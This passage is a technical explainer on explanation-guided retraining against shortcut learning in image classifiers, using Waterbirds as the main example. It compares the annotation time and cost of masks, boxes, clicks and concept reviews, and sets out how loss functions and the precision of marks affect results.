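# Annotation cost and cheaper feedback for explanation-guided retraining

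## How explanations are used to correct a model

Explanation-guided retraining corrects a machine-learning model that reaches right answers for wrong reasons. Someone inspects an explanation of the model's predictions, typically a heatmap laid over an image, and marks what the model should not rely on. The developer then trains the model further, using both these marks and the ordinary labels. Researchers also call the technique explanatory interactive learning or model guidance. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) presented an early version, which used expert annotations to penalise a network's sensitivity to the wrong parts of its input.

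Explanation-guided retraining addresses shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, collects examples: diagnostic models that relied on hospital identifiers, image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags, and a factory model that judged product quality by production speed instead of the forces on the metal. Labels alone do not prevent this, because a label gives the right answer for an image without showing which part of the image justifies it. When the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature, the model tends to learn the shortcut. Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the task, since the scenery behind a bird is irrelevant to naming the bird but essential to naming its habitat.

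### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Most of the evidence on cheap feedback involves one small dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds appear against ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds against forest. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

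*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) introduced Waterbirds-100, a harder variant of Waterbirds in which the training correlation is perfect.

| Images | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, training | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds-100, training | 3,694 | 0 | 0 | 1,101 |
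| Both, test | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 |

Ordinary accuracy hides a model's reliance on the background. A rule that used only the background would correctly label 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images. It would score about 95% on new data with the same mix, but 50% on the balanced test set. Real networks use both the bird and the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that fitted every training image. Its test accuracy was 97.3% when averaged in the proportions of the training data, but 60.0% on its weakest group. Waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the training mix, so getting all of them wrong would lower the average by only about one percentage point.

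The usual measure is therefore worst-group accuracy. The evaluator computes accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut (four in Waterbirds) and reports the lowest, which in Waterbirds is usually the accuracy on waterbirds on land. This requires knowing what the shortcut is and having test images, sorted by group, in which it fails.

An ordinary network does much worse on Waterbirds-100. Petryk and colleagues measured 69.8% accuracy with the four groups weighted equally and 34.3% on the worst group, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points over ten runs. Rao, Böhle and colleagues used a different type of network in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) and got 68.7% overall and 43.4% on the worst group. These uncorrected baselines differ by nine points on the worst group, so gains are only comparable within a single paper.

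Petryk and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows why feedback is needed. They kept the Waterbirds-100 training images and labels but relabelled the validation and test images so that the background was the right answer. The ordinary network now scored 86.8% across groups and 72.9% on the worst group. Ordinary training had produced a better background classifier than bird classifier. Because the training labels fit both tasks equally well, only information from outside the labels can show which task the developer meant.

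Some of that information can come from the validation set, the images that developers set aside for choosing training settings. Petryk and colleagues list a balanced validation set for Waterbirds-100, whereas Rao and colleagues describe theirs as perfectly correlated, like the training data. Settings that work without the shortcut score better on a balanced set, so developers are more likely to choose them. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the validation set would typically be skewed in practice, which would make tuning harder.

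Waterbirds is old and artificial, but it is still not trivial. *SpurLens* (2025) tested several multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, by asking whether an image contains a waterbird. All of them showed significant gaps linked to spurious cues. The paper reasonably cautions that some errors may occur because pasted composites are odd images.

### Attribution maps and concept directions

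An attribution map is a heatmap that scores how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. A simple one uses the input gradient, which measures how much the score for a class such as "waterbird" would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Another, Grad-CAM, uses the coarse grid of features near the end of the network and gives most weight to those that raise the class score. These maps can be easy to read. In an example from *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025), a network misclassifies a landbird over water as a waterbird, and the Grad-CAM map attributes the error to the water.

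Each map covers one image, while a concept direction applies to all of them. A network turns every image into a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept direction is a vector in that space that represents one concept, such as "forest". *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses the more common name, concept activation vector (CAV). Researchers fit the vector using images with and without the concept. If *h* is the list of activations for an image and *v* is the direction, scaled to length one, then the dot product *v*·*h* measures how strongly the image expresses the concept. The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a straight line in this space, an assumption researchers still debate.

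Neither kind of explanation is a direct record of the model's reasoning. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that attribution maps often misrepresent the model they describe.

### The correction loop

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reduces the methods it compares to one procedure. The developer trains a model on labels as usual, selects some examples, and shows a person the model's predictions and explanations for them. The person returns corrections, and the developer retrains the model on the enlarged set of annotations. The developer repeats this until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

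Selection can be random, as it was for all six methods in their comparison, or can favour examples the model is uncertain about. Teso and Kersting (2018) warn in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* that explanations from a barely trained model can be arbitrarily bad, and suggest showing them only after some initial rounds.

The last step is to test the model on data without the shortcut. Checking the explanations is not enough, because training against one kind of explanation map reliably improves that kind of map without necessarily improving the model. In one dataset used by Friedrich and colleagues, each image is a handwritten digit with a telltale square added. After retraining with a penalty on input gradients, the explanation's focus on the square fell to 0.0% as measured by input gradients, but it was still 13.3% by Grad-CAM and 32.1% by LIME, a third explanation method. On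 photographs of skin lesions, a penalty on Grad-CAM maps cut the focus on the shortcut from 35.2% to 0.9%, as measured by Grad-CAM, while test accuracy stayed at 88.4%.

### How feedback enters training

The commonest route adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is large when the predicted labels are wrong, and the explanation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ is large when the explanation does not match the feedback, for instance when much of the attribution falls outside the bird. The explanation must be differentiable so that the training algorithm can calculate which changes to the network would reduce the explanation loss.

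The weight λ sets how much the feedback counts relative to the labels. At zero, this is ordinary training. As λ rises, the model fits the labels somewhat less closely and agrees more with the feedback. On data that still contains the shortcut, this often lowers accuracy, because the shortcut still works there and the penalty discourages the model from using it. Rao and colleagues found this trade-off on two standard photo collections. They kept every model that no other model beat on all their measures at once, rather than choosing a single best one. On Waterbirds-100, where the correlation doesn't hold in the test data, guidance raised accuracy.

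A value of λ means little outside its own set-up, because the two losses are in different units. Petryk and colleagues tried 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 and chose 10,000. If the validation set is skewed so that the shortcut works there too, validation accuracy will tend to be higher with a small λ, and choosing λ by that accuracy will tend to leave the fault in place.

The other approach changes the training data instead of the loss. Teso and Kersting turn each correction into new training examples, which are copies of the original with the same label but with random or substitute content in the irrelevant part. For example, the copies could show the same bird against several different backgrounds. This method needs no access to the network's gradients, so it works with any kind of model.

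*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) also reweights existing examples. Once a user has rejected the background concepts, the method gives a waterbird on a beach a low weight and a waterbird on grass a high one, which weakens the link between background and label. It then blends pictures of rejected concepts into the images that follow the pattern, for example bamboo into a waterbird on water. Reweighting alone requires some images that break the pattern. Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land, but Waterbirds-100 has none, so there the developer has to make new images or use the explanation loss.

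### Three forms of feedback

An annotator can mark a region of the image by drawing a mask, a per-pixel outline, around the bird. The developer can use this mask as object-region feedback, which shows the model what to use. Marking the forest or the water gives spurious-region feedback, which shows the model what to ignore. On Waterbirds one outline supplies both, because everything outside the bird is background. In general the two differ, and Friedrich and colleagues note that people usually find it easier to say what is irrelevant than exactly what is relevant. They add that rewarding the model for using the right region does not guarantee that it stops using the wrong one.

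To give a **wrong-reason mark**, the annotator judges the explanation for one image. For example, a model may correctly label a landbird in front of bamboo while its attribution map is brightest on the bamboo. The annotator marks the image "wrong reason" and may also point out the bamboo as the faulty part. Teso and Kersting distinguish three outcomes for any example. If the prediction and explanation are both right, the annotator does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the annotator only needs to correct the label. The wrong-reason mark is for the third outcome, a right prediction with a wrong explanation, which an annotator checking only labels would accept as correct. The mark alone is quick to give, but it doesn't tell the training method which part of the explanation was wrong.

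An annotator can correct a model by reviewing a list of concepts instead of individual images. Enouen and Galhotra worked with concept bottleneck models, which first score an image for readable concepts and then predict the label from those scores. In one such model, the top five concepts for "landbird" included "olive crown", "forest" and "tree". A user can reject "forest" once for the whole dataset. The model had roughly 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 4,795 training images. However, a user of this system cannot reject a concept for one class and keep it for another. Rejecting a concept can also miss near-synonyms. When Enouen and Galhotra removed the rejected concepts and simply retrained on the same data, "bamboo" appeared among the top landbird concepts.

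### What a planner has to decide

The first decision is which form of feedback to collect, which depends as much on the shortcut as on the price. A mask can only separate things that occupy different pixels. Petryk and colleagues give the example of a model that relies on race to estimate a person's age, where no outline can separate the two. Waterbirds is about as favourable to region feedback as a dataset can be, because its birds were cut out and pasted onto backgrounds.

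The loss doesn't require feedback on every image, so the planner needs to know how small the annotated fraction can be, and how rough the marks can be, before the benefit disappears.

A domain expert, a paid annotator, or another model must supply the feedback. Benchmark results can obscure this cost. As *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) notes, Waterbirds comes with pixel-level bird masks, so researchers who use it don't have to pay for annotation. A hospital using its own scans may not have such masks.

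Finally, the planner must decide how to check the result. A rise in worst-group accuracy doesn't by itself show that the feedback helped, because retraining also changes other things that can greatly affect accuracy, such as the length of training. When Sagawa and colleagues trained their ordinary network for one pass over the data instead of 300, with no feedback in either case, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.8% and worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 6.7%. A fair test therefore needs a comparison model that had the same further training and tuning, but no feedback.

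## What each kind of feedback costs to collect

Most published cost estimates for image annotation come from a few timings that researchers took while building datasets for segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. The timings also apply to correcting shortcuts, since drawing a box around a bird takes equally long whatever the box is for, but some of them include work that a developer with labelled images can skip.

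### Times for labels, boxes and masks

One set of annotation times recurs in studies of annotation budgets. The times are for PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes, where the average image shows 1.5 classes and 2.8 objects. *Budget-aware Semi-Supervised Semantic and Instance Segmentation* (Bellver, Salvador and colleagues, 2019) puts the time to annotate one image at 20 seconds for image-level labels (a list of the classes present), 38.1 seconds for boxes and 239.7 seconds for full masks. *Mask-guided sample selection for Semi-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (Bellver, Salvador and colleagues, 2020) reuses these times without measuring them again.

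All but the box figure come from Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015), in *What's the Point*, who had also borrowed them. An earlier eye-tracking study supplied the rate of one second to decide whether a class is present, hence 20 seconds for 20 classes. For masks, they took the 22 worker hours that the makers of COCO, another photo collection, had reported for 1,000 masks, which is 79 seconds each. Bellver and colleagues added 7 seconds per box, from a study in which annotators clicked the outermost points of each object. Both totals also include 18.5 seconds for ruling out the absent classes:

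$$18.5 + 2.8 \times 7 = 38.1 \qquad\qquad 18.5 + 2.8 \times 79 = 239.7$$

Bearman and colleagues timed two rougher kinds of annotation themselves. Workers took a median of 2.4 seconds to click on the first object of a class and 10.9 seconds to draw a squiggle on one.

Drawing a mask takes 79 seconds, 11 times as long as the 7 seconds for a box. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) also counts the time COCO's workers spent naming categories and locating objects, which brings the totals to 122.4 seconds for a mask and 50.2 for a box, a ratio of only 2.4. These totals are the right comparison for someone starting from unlabelled photographs. In explanation-guided retraining the labels already exist, so the drawing times alone are the better guide.

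### Masks drawn with a model's help

Segmentation models can now propose an outline for a person to correct. In *Segment Anything* (2023), annotators working this way took 34 seconds per mask at first, 14 once the model had improved, and 34 again on harder objects. They were encouraged to move on to the next image if a mask took more than 30 seconds, which lowers the average. Its successor, *SAM 2* (2024), reached 4.5 seconds per frame, but only on video, where the model can carry a mask from one frame to the next. Annotators took 37.8 seconds per frame when they masked each one from scratch with the older model. A fair range for separate photographs is 14 to 38 seconds.

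Larger claimed speed-ups need checking, because the manual time in the comparison is often an estimate. *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators* (2019) measured 34 seconds per corrected mask. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a critical review of such claims, points out that the 2019 paper's headline comparison sets this against an estimated 108 seconds for a COCO mask. *Segment Anything* describes its 14 seconds as 6.5 times faster than COCO, which implies 91 seconds. Comparisons have therefore used 79, 91 or 108 seconds as the manual time for the same COCO masks.

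Matched trials show smaller savings. In *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), one trained annotator outlined the same 253 objects in kitchen videos with and without AI tools, on different days. The tools saved a quarter of the time at equal quality. *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) reports a saving of about 94% on its easiest dataset, where boundaries are sharp and high-contrast, but only 33% on chest X-rays. *SAM 3* (2025) tested fine-grained food concepts that its model had not trained on. Annotators spent 236 seconds outlining every instance of a concept by hand, 205 when they started from the model's masks, and 152 when other models had also checked those masks. The proportional saving was largest when the concept was absent, with the time falling from 71 seconds to 6.

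*Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (Shaeri, Woo and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for the task closest to shortcut correction. Twelve people corrected segmentation errors of the kind a model makes when it treats everything blue as sky. Each image took 95 seconds with pixel-level annotation, 54 with click-based refinement, and 24 with an interface that highlighted likely errors. Sporring notes that the highlighting interface changed the editing tools, the feedback and the model fitting together, so the trial doesn't show which change saved time.

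### Expert time in medicine

Outlining an organ in a medical scan can take much longer than outlining a bird. Sporring describes a study in which one physician outlined the heart in 933 CT scans using RootPainter3D, a tool that learned from the physician's corrections. The last ten scans took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand. The 122-second average excludes the slower early scans, when the physician was in effect training the tool.

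It can be hard to show that faster annotation saves money. XpertLoop, a system in which radiologists correct a model's masks, cut the time for outlining tumours by up to 48.2%. The estimated saving was $5.63 per examination, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of $7.26 to a saving of $26.09. The estimate excludes the cost of developing and running the system.

A hospital can take an expert's hourly rate from its own payroll, but annotation time changes the plan. Annotating 48 hearts at 421 seconds each takes 5.6 hours, whereas a crowdworker could draw boxes around 48 birds in under six minutes.

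### What crowdworkers receive

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, price a crowdworker's label at 1.2 cents and a box at 3.6 cents. They took both prices from a pricing page of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The same amounts are the lowest options in AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice*, a documentation page listing what customers may pay workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The options run up to $1.20, with masks starting at 84 cents, and AWS advises customers to offer more for boxes that take longer.

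These are therefore minimum payments rather than measured costs. Paying 3.6 cents for a seven-second box is about $18.50 an hour, and paying 84 cents for a 79-second mask is about $38 an hour, given the drawing times above. A mask costs 23 times as much as a box but takes 11 times as long to draw.

### A budget for Waterbirds

The table below applies these figures to the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, assuming one bird in each.

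| Feedback | Items | Seconds per item | Annotator time | Minimum AWS payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask on every image | 4,795 | 79 | 105 hours | $4,028 |
| Model-assisted mask on every image | 4,795 | 14–38 | 19–51 hours | – |
| Box on every image | 4,795 | 7 | 9.3 hours | $173 |
| Click on every bird | 4,795 | 2.4 | 3.2 hours | $58 |
| Box on 1% of images | 48 | 7 | 6 minutes | $1.73 |
| Yes/no judgement on 1,000 images | 1,000 | 0.8–4 (assumed) | 13–67 minutes | $12 |
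| Review of 30 concepts | 30 | 10 (assumed) | 5 minutes | – |

The time estimates for yes/no judgements come from similar tasks. In *From colouring-in to pointillism* (2022), annotators took 0.8 seconds to say whether a marked point in an image belonged to a given class, and were told not to overthink it. In *Large-scale interactive object segmentation*, people needed about four seconds to decide that a mask was good enough. Judging a heatmap, or a counterfactual image (one altered just enough to change the model's prediction), is probably closer to the slower task.

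Ten seconds per concept is a guess. The work is light enough that participants in the user study of *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) did it for nine classification tasks. But a careful reviewer who looks at example images for each concept could easily take a minute per concept, which would bring the total to half an hour.

Annotating fewer images saves more time than simplifying the marks. Drawing boxes instead of masks cuts drawing time by 91%, while annotating only 1% of the images cuts it by 99%. Drawing full masks on 48 images would take only about an hour.

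### What these prices leave out

At this scale the annotation itself may be the smallest item in the budget. The table omits several others:

- Someone has to find the shortcut. Annotators can box birds without knowing it, but measuring worst-group accuracy depends on it.
- Annotators need training. Those on the VISOR project became up to twice as fast as it went on, and a 48-image job ends long before that happens.
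- Some feedback needs an expert, who costs more per hour and may have little time to give.
- Quality checks multiply the price. Bearman and colleagues planted 10 test images in every batch of 50, so a fifth of the work produced no new annotations, and 7.2% of clicks still landed on the wrong class. The pointillism project put each question to two or three people. In an example from AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI*, three reviews per page turn 1.2 cents into 3.6. Concept reviews may need several people too: when users marked spurious concepts in one kind of model, Enouen and Galhotra found average agreement of only 51.4% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift, another image dataset.
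- Retraining takes computing time, and developers usually repeat it for several values of λ, the weight on the feedback. A penalty on pixel-level attribution maps requires an extra pass back through the whole network. Rao and colleagues made training 1.7 times faster, with similar gains in where the maps pointed, by applying the penalty at a middle layer.
- Tuning works best on a validation set free of the shortcut, and such images may be scarce.

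The last item alone can take longer than giving the feedback. About 5% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set appear on land. To find 100 more at that rate, someone would have to check about 2,000 waterbird photographs. At one second each, this takes 33 minutes, roughly six times as long as boxing the 48 birds. This estimate assumes that the photographs exist and already have labels. If the shortcut holds perfectly, as in Waterbirds-100, the same source will contain no waterbirds on land, and the developer has to photograph or construct examples.

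### Cost per point of worst-group accuracy

A developer pays for annotation in order to make the model work on the group it currently fails. The useful unit is therefore the cost of raising worst-group accuracy by one percentage point:

$$\text{cost per point} = \frac{F + nc}{A_{\text{guided}} - A_{\text{control}}}$$

Here *n* is the number of annotations and *c* is the cost of each. *F* covers the costs that don't grow with *n*, such as finding the shortcut and assembling test images. The two accuracies are those of the guided model and a control model retrained without feedback.

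Boxing every Waterbirds image takes 100 times as long as boxing 1% of them, but fixed time narrows the gap. If the fixed time *F* is ten hours, the totals are 19.3 and 10.1 hours, so boxing everything would be worth it if it produced more than about 1.9 times the gain from boxing 1%.

The drawing time needed per percentage point of accuracy depends as much on how far accuracy rises as on how long each box takes. With boxes on 1% of Waterbirds-100, Rao and colleagues raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, or 26 seconds of drawing per point. They call this the worst group, but their full results show lower accuracy on landbirds on water, which rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%, or 105 seconds per point. When they guided an ordinary ResNet-50 at its final layer with the same number of boxes, accuracy on the lowest group rose from 39.6% to 56.1%, or 20 seconds per point. The time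 per box was the same throughout, but the choice of network and layer changed the time per point on the lowest group fivefold.

Segmentation research has the same problem. Bearman and colleagues concluded that, for a fixed budget, clicks on many images train a better model than masks on a few. Four years later, Bellver and colleagues used the same mask and label times and concluded that a few full masks work better than a larger number of weak labels. The two studies used different networks and training methods, and got different value from each kind of annotation.

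Few studies report both how long annotation took and how much it improved the model. Those that correct shortcuts often use masks or boxes that came with the dataset, so they have no annotation time to record. Those that time annotators usually measure only the quality of the masks, which is a poor proxy for what a model learns from them. Sporring cites a trial in which five people annotated microscope images with two tools at the same speed, 0.7 seconds per object. The tool that gave slightly less accurate annotations led to the better model, with a mean segmentation accuracy of 0.51 against 0.42 on new images.

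### Whether explanations pay for themselves

Tao and Shokri compare accuracy with cost for a developer who starts with unlabelled images and can buy either more labels or fewer labels with explanations. The explanations are object-region feedback, in which a small rectangle marks the part of the image that justifies the label. Their method alternates between training the whole network on the labels and adjusting one added layer so that the network's features for the full image resemble those for the same image with everything outside the rectangle blanked out.

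Explanations reportedly cut the number of training images needed by a factor of 3 to 10. The evidence comes from two synthetic datasets of small greyscale drawings, neither of which contains shortcuts. In one, the task is to tell whether a triangle points up or down. In the other, it is to tell a "fox" with a triangular head from a "cat" with a round one. On the fox and cat task, training on 50 images with explanations gave 75.0% accuracy, while training on labels alone took 500 images to reach 75.4%.

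A label with an explanation costs 4.8 cents, four times as much as a label alone, so the method saves money only if it cuts the number of images more than fourfold. In the most favourable case, 50 explained images replaced 500 labelled ones and cost $2.40 instead of $6. But 500 explained images, which cost $24, gave about the same performance as 1,500 labelled ones, which cost $18. The saving also depends on the training method. When Tao and Shokri used the explanations as a penalty on input gradients, the older method, 50 images gave 61.0%, hardly better than the 59.4% from labels alone.

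They tested shortcuts separately by training on images with an added square whose position or colour gave away the class, then testing on clean images. More labels did not help. On foxes and cats, accuracy with labels alone was 62.0% with 50 training images and 60.1% with 1,000, while accuracy with explanations was about 73% at both sizes. The 3-to-10-fold saving does not apply here, because labels alone did not match the accuracy with explanations at any number of labels they tried.

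Tao and Shokri also added coloured squares to 60 photographs of two nearly identical bird species, and explanations raised accuracy on clean photographs from 69.8% to 87.8%. At 3.6 cents each, 60 rectangles cost $2.16, or 12 cents per point of average accuracy. That price assumes the workers already know to mark the beak. It is the only feature that separates the two species, and Tao and Shokri had to look that up on a birdwatching website.

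## Marking regions: which ones, how precisely, and on how many images

A developer who collects region feedback has to decide which part of each image to mark, how precisely to mark it, and how many images to mark. Rough marks on a small share of the images are often enough to change a model's attribution maps. Accuracy on the failing group usually improves much less, and few experiments measure how this accuracy depends on the number of marks.

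### Which region to mark

Most later methods adapt a loss that Ross and colleagues called "right for the right reasons". The annotator marks the pixels that the model should ignore, and the loss is the network's squared sensitivity to those pixels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^{2}$$

Here $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel *d* of image *n* is forbidden and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the network's probability for class *k*. The derivative measures how much a small change to the pixel would change the log-probabilities. A forbidden pixel with a derivative of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the loss, one with a derivative of 2 adds 4, and an allowed pixel adds nothing. An image without a mask has *A* = 0 everywhere, so only its label affects training.

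Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large derivatives on the relevant pixels instead. They decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large those derivatives should be, whereas the target for irrelevant pixels is zero. Even on relevant pixels, derivatives should be small when an image is far from the boundary between classes.

They also suggest a way to set λ, the weight on the feedback, without shortcut-free validation images: raise it until the classification and explanation terms are about the same size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

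Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, compared spurious-region and object-region feedback. They added a bright square to one corner of the images in Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. In one version the corner was random, and in the other each class had its own corner. They trained one network per condition and measured how well its Grad-CAM maps overlapped the garment using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match.

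| | No feedback | Object-region | Spurious-region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random corner: overlap with garment | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Random corner: accuracy | 87.65% | 85.20% | 85.53% |
| Corner set by class: overlap with garment | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Corner set by class: accuracy | 88.00% | 84.50% | 86.21% |

Hagos and colleagues conclude that spurious-region feedback is more valuable. Their maps support this, but their accuracy figures are weak evidence because both kinds of feedback lowered accuracy, and in the random-corner version they differed by only 33 of 10,000 test images. They give only one formula, a penalty on attribution inside a mask, and don't explain how they adapted it to object masks.

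The larger problem is that the squares had probably not misled Hagos and colleagues' network much. On another version of decoy Fashion-MNIST, Friedrich and colleagues found that a penalty on the square raised accuracy by 31.1 points. Hagos and colleagues quote the resulting accuracy as 89.4%, which implies 58.3% for the uncorrected network. Their own network reached 87.65% with no feedback, so there was little for feedback to correct. They also had exact masks for every image, and they acknowledge that real annotators would not match these. Drawing 60,000 masks by hand at 79 seconds each would take about 1,300 hours.

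Friedrich and colleagues offer a better test, because the shortcut did mislead their networks. On clothing images, rewarding attribution on the garment lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while penalizing attribution on the square raised it by 31.1. On handwritten digits, the reward raised accuracy by 17.7 points and the penalty by 19.9. The clothing result is not conclusive, because the same reward method gained 21 points there when its masks were incomplete, which suggests that its performance depended heavily on training settings.

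An object mask can also be used to penalise attribution outside the object. Rao and colleagues tested four losses using boxes drawn around objects. One loss rewarded attribution inside the box but ignored the rest of the image, and it barely changed the maps. The losses that penalised attribution outside the box worked much better. Penalising attribution to the wrong region therefore seems to matter most, and the annotator can specify that region by marking either it or the region the model should use. In Waterbirds, one box around the bird is enough, but for a hospital tag in a scan it is simpler to box the tag.

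If annotators mark only the known shortcut, the model may rely on another one. Friedrich and colleagues penalised reliance on coloured patches in photographs of skin lesions, and the new attribution maps then highlighted the dark corners of the images, another probable shortcut that nobody had marked. Penalising everything outside an object mask would have covered both, but it also penalises useful context, which may lower accuracy when the new images resemble the training data.

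Masks can alter the training images as well as the loss. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared both uses of the same masks. They placed Fashion-MNIST garments on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background type that matched the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. One method added training views that showed only the garment. Two others changed the loss, either to penalise attribution outside the garment or to push the attribution map to match the mask.

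Training on the garment-only views raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points, compared with at most 1.6 for the losses on attribution maps. The advantage was clearest for the square and for strongly correlated backgrounds, both of which a mask can remove. It was weaker for the colour cast, because the garment-only view still contains the cast. All these gains are probably overestimates, since Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on test images without the shortcut, and developers often lack such images.

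A developer who has already paid for clean masks should therefore try object-only images as well as an attribution loss. Tao and Shokri's method is similar but cheaper. It blanks out everything outside a rectangle, so some of the background remains.

### How precise the marks must be

How much precision is necessary depends on the loss. Rao and colleagues assess attribution maps with the energy pointing game (EPG) score, the share of positive attribution that falls inside the marked region:

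$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_i M_i A_i^{+}}{\sum_i A_i^{+}}$$

$M_i$ is 1 for pixels inside the mark and 0 for pixels outside it, and $A_i^{+}$ is the attribution at pixel *i*, with negative values set to zero. The score depends partly on the size of the mark. If a box covers 60% of an image, a map spread evenly over the image scores 0.6, so scores are comparable only when the images and boxes are the same.

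Their Energy loss is this score with its sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Energy}} = -\text{EPG}$$

Minimising it moves attribution into the box. The older L1 loss instead compares the map with the mask pixel by pixel:

$$\mathcal{L}_{L1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left|M_i - \hat{A}_i^{+}\right|$$

*N* is the number of pixels, and $\hat{A}_i^{+}$ is the positive attribution map divided by its largest value. The L1 loss is zero only when the map is 1 everywhere inside the box and 0 everywhere outside.

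Suppose an image is a row of four pixels and the bird occupies only the first. A tight box covers pixel 1, and a loose box covers pixels 1 and 2. The table compares three possible attribution maps.

| Attribution on pixels 1 to 4 | Energy, tight box | L1, tight box | Energy, loose box | L1, loose box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (bird only) | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 (bird and nearby background) | −0.50 | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
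| 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2 (bird and distant background) | −0.80 | 0.06 | −0.80 | 0.31 |

With the tight box, both losses are lowest for the bird-only map. With the loose box, the L1 loss for that map rises to 0.25, because pixel 2 is inside the box but has no attribution. The L1 loss falls to zero for the map that puts half its attribution on background. Training with L1 therefore pushes the network towards using any background the annotator accidentally included in the box.

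The Energy loss is the same for both maps, so a loose box does no active harm. But the network can rely on any background inside the box without penalty. If the shortcut touches the object, as water touches a swimming bird, a loose box includes some of the shortcut, which the network can still use.

Rao and colleagues tested how precise the boxes need to be by enlarging the PASCAL VOC training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50% and scoring the attribution maps against the original boxes. Results hardly changed with the Energy loss but got steadily worse with L1. They also used segmentation masks to measure how much of the attribution inside each box fell on the object itself, and the Energy loss again did better.

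This experiment measured maps on a dataset without a planted shortcut. It did not include Waterbirds-100, so the effect of loose boxes on worst-group accuracy is unknown. Even so, the result is a good reason to collect boxes, which take seven seconds each, before masks, which take 79 seconds each.

L1 still suits a developer who wants complete outlines to show to users, because it had the best intersection over union (IoU) scores. IoU is the area shared by the thresholded map and the box, divided by the total area they cover, so a map that fills the box scores well. A map that highlights only part of the bird is fine for correcting a shortcut.

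Some newer losses need precise masks. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) minimises the mean attribution outside the mask minus the mean attribution inside it. In the four-pixel example with the loose box, this gives −0.5 for the bird-only map and −1 for the map that fills the box, so the loss favours the map that fills the box, the same weakness as L1. *CAMAL* largely avoids this problem by using segmentation masks. In tests on fine-grained classification rather than planted shortcuts, it produced much better-aligned maps with similar or better accuracy.

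The original squared penalty also depends on the scale of the attributions. Halving every derivative in a network cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing which pixels matter most. The classification loss limits this, but the network can still lower the penalty partly by becoming less sensitive to everything. A ratio such as EPG does not change when all attributions shrink by the same factor. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the squared penalty by the total squared sensitivity to correct for scale.

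It is safer to make a spurious-region mask too small than too large. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) added a coloured patch to images and deliberately corrupted the masks that marked it. Enlarging the masks hurt most, because the penalty then also covered part of the object. Shifting them also hurt, especially with large patches, while shrinking them had little effect.

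This result has the same explanation as the one for object boxes, though the two may look like opposites. The penalty applies outside an object box and inside a spurious-region mask, so a loose box and a tight mask both keep it off the object. Annotators should therefore draw loosely around a bird and tightly around a tag. A box that cuts off part of the bird would probably do harm, but Rao and colleagues did not test this because they only enlarged their boxes.

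Friedrich and colleagues tested marks that covered only part of the telltale square. The table gives the percentage-point gain in test accuracy over the uncorrected network.

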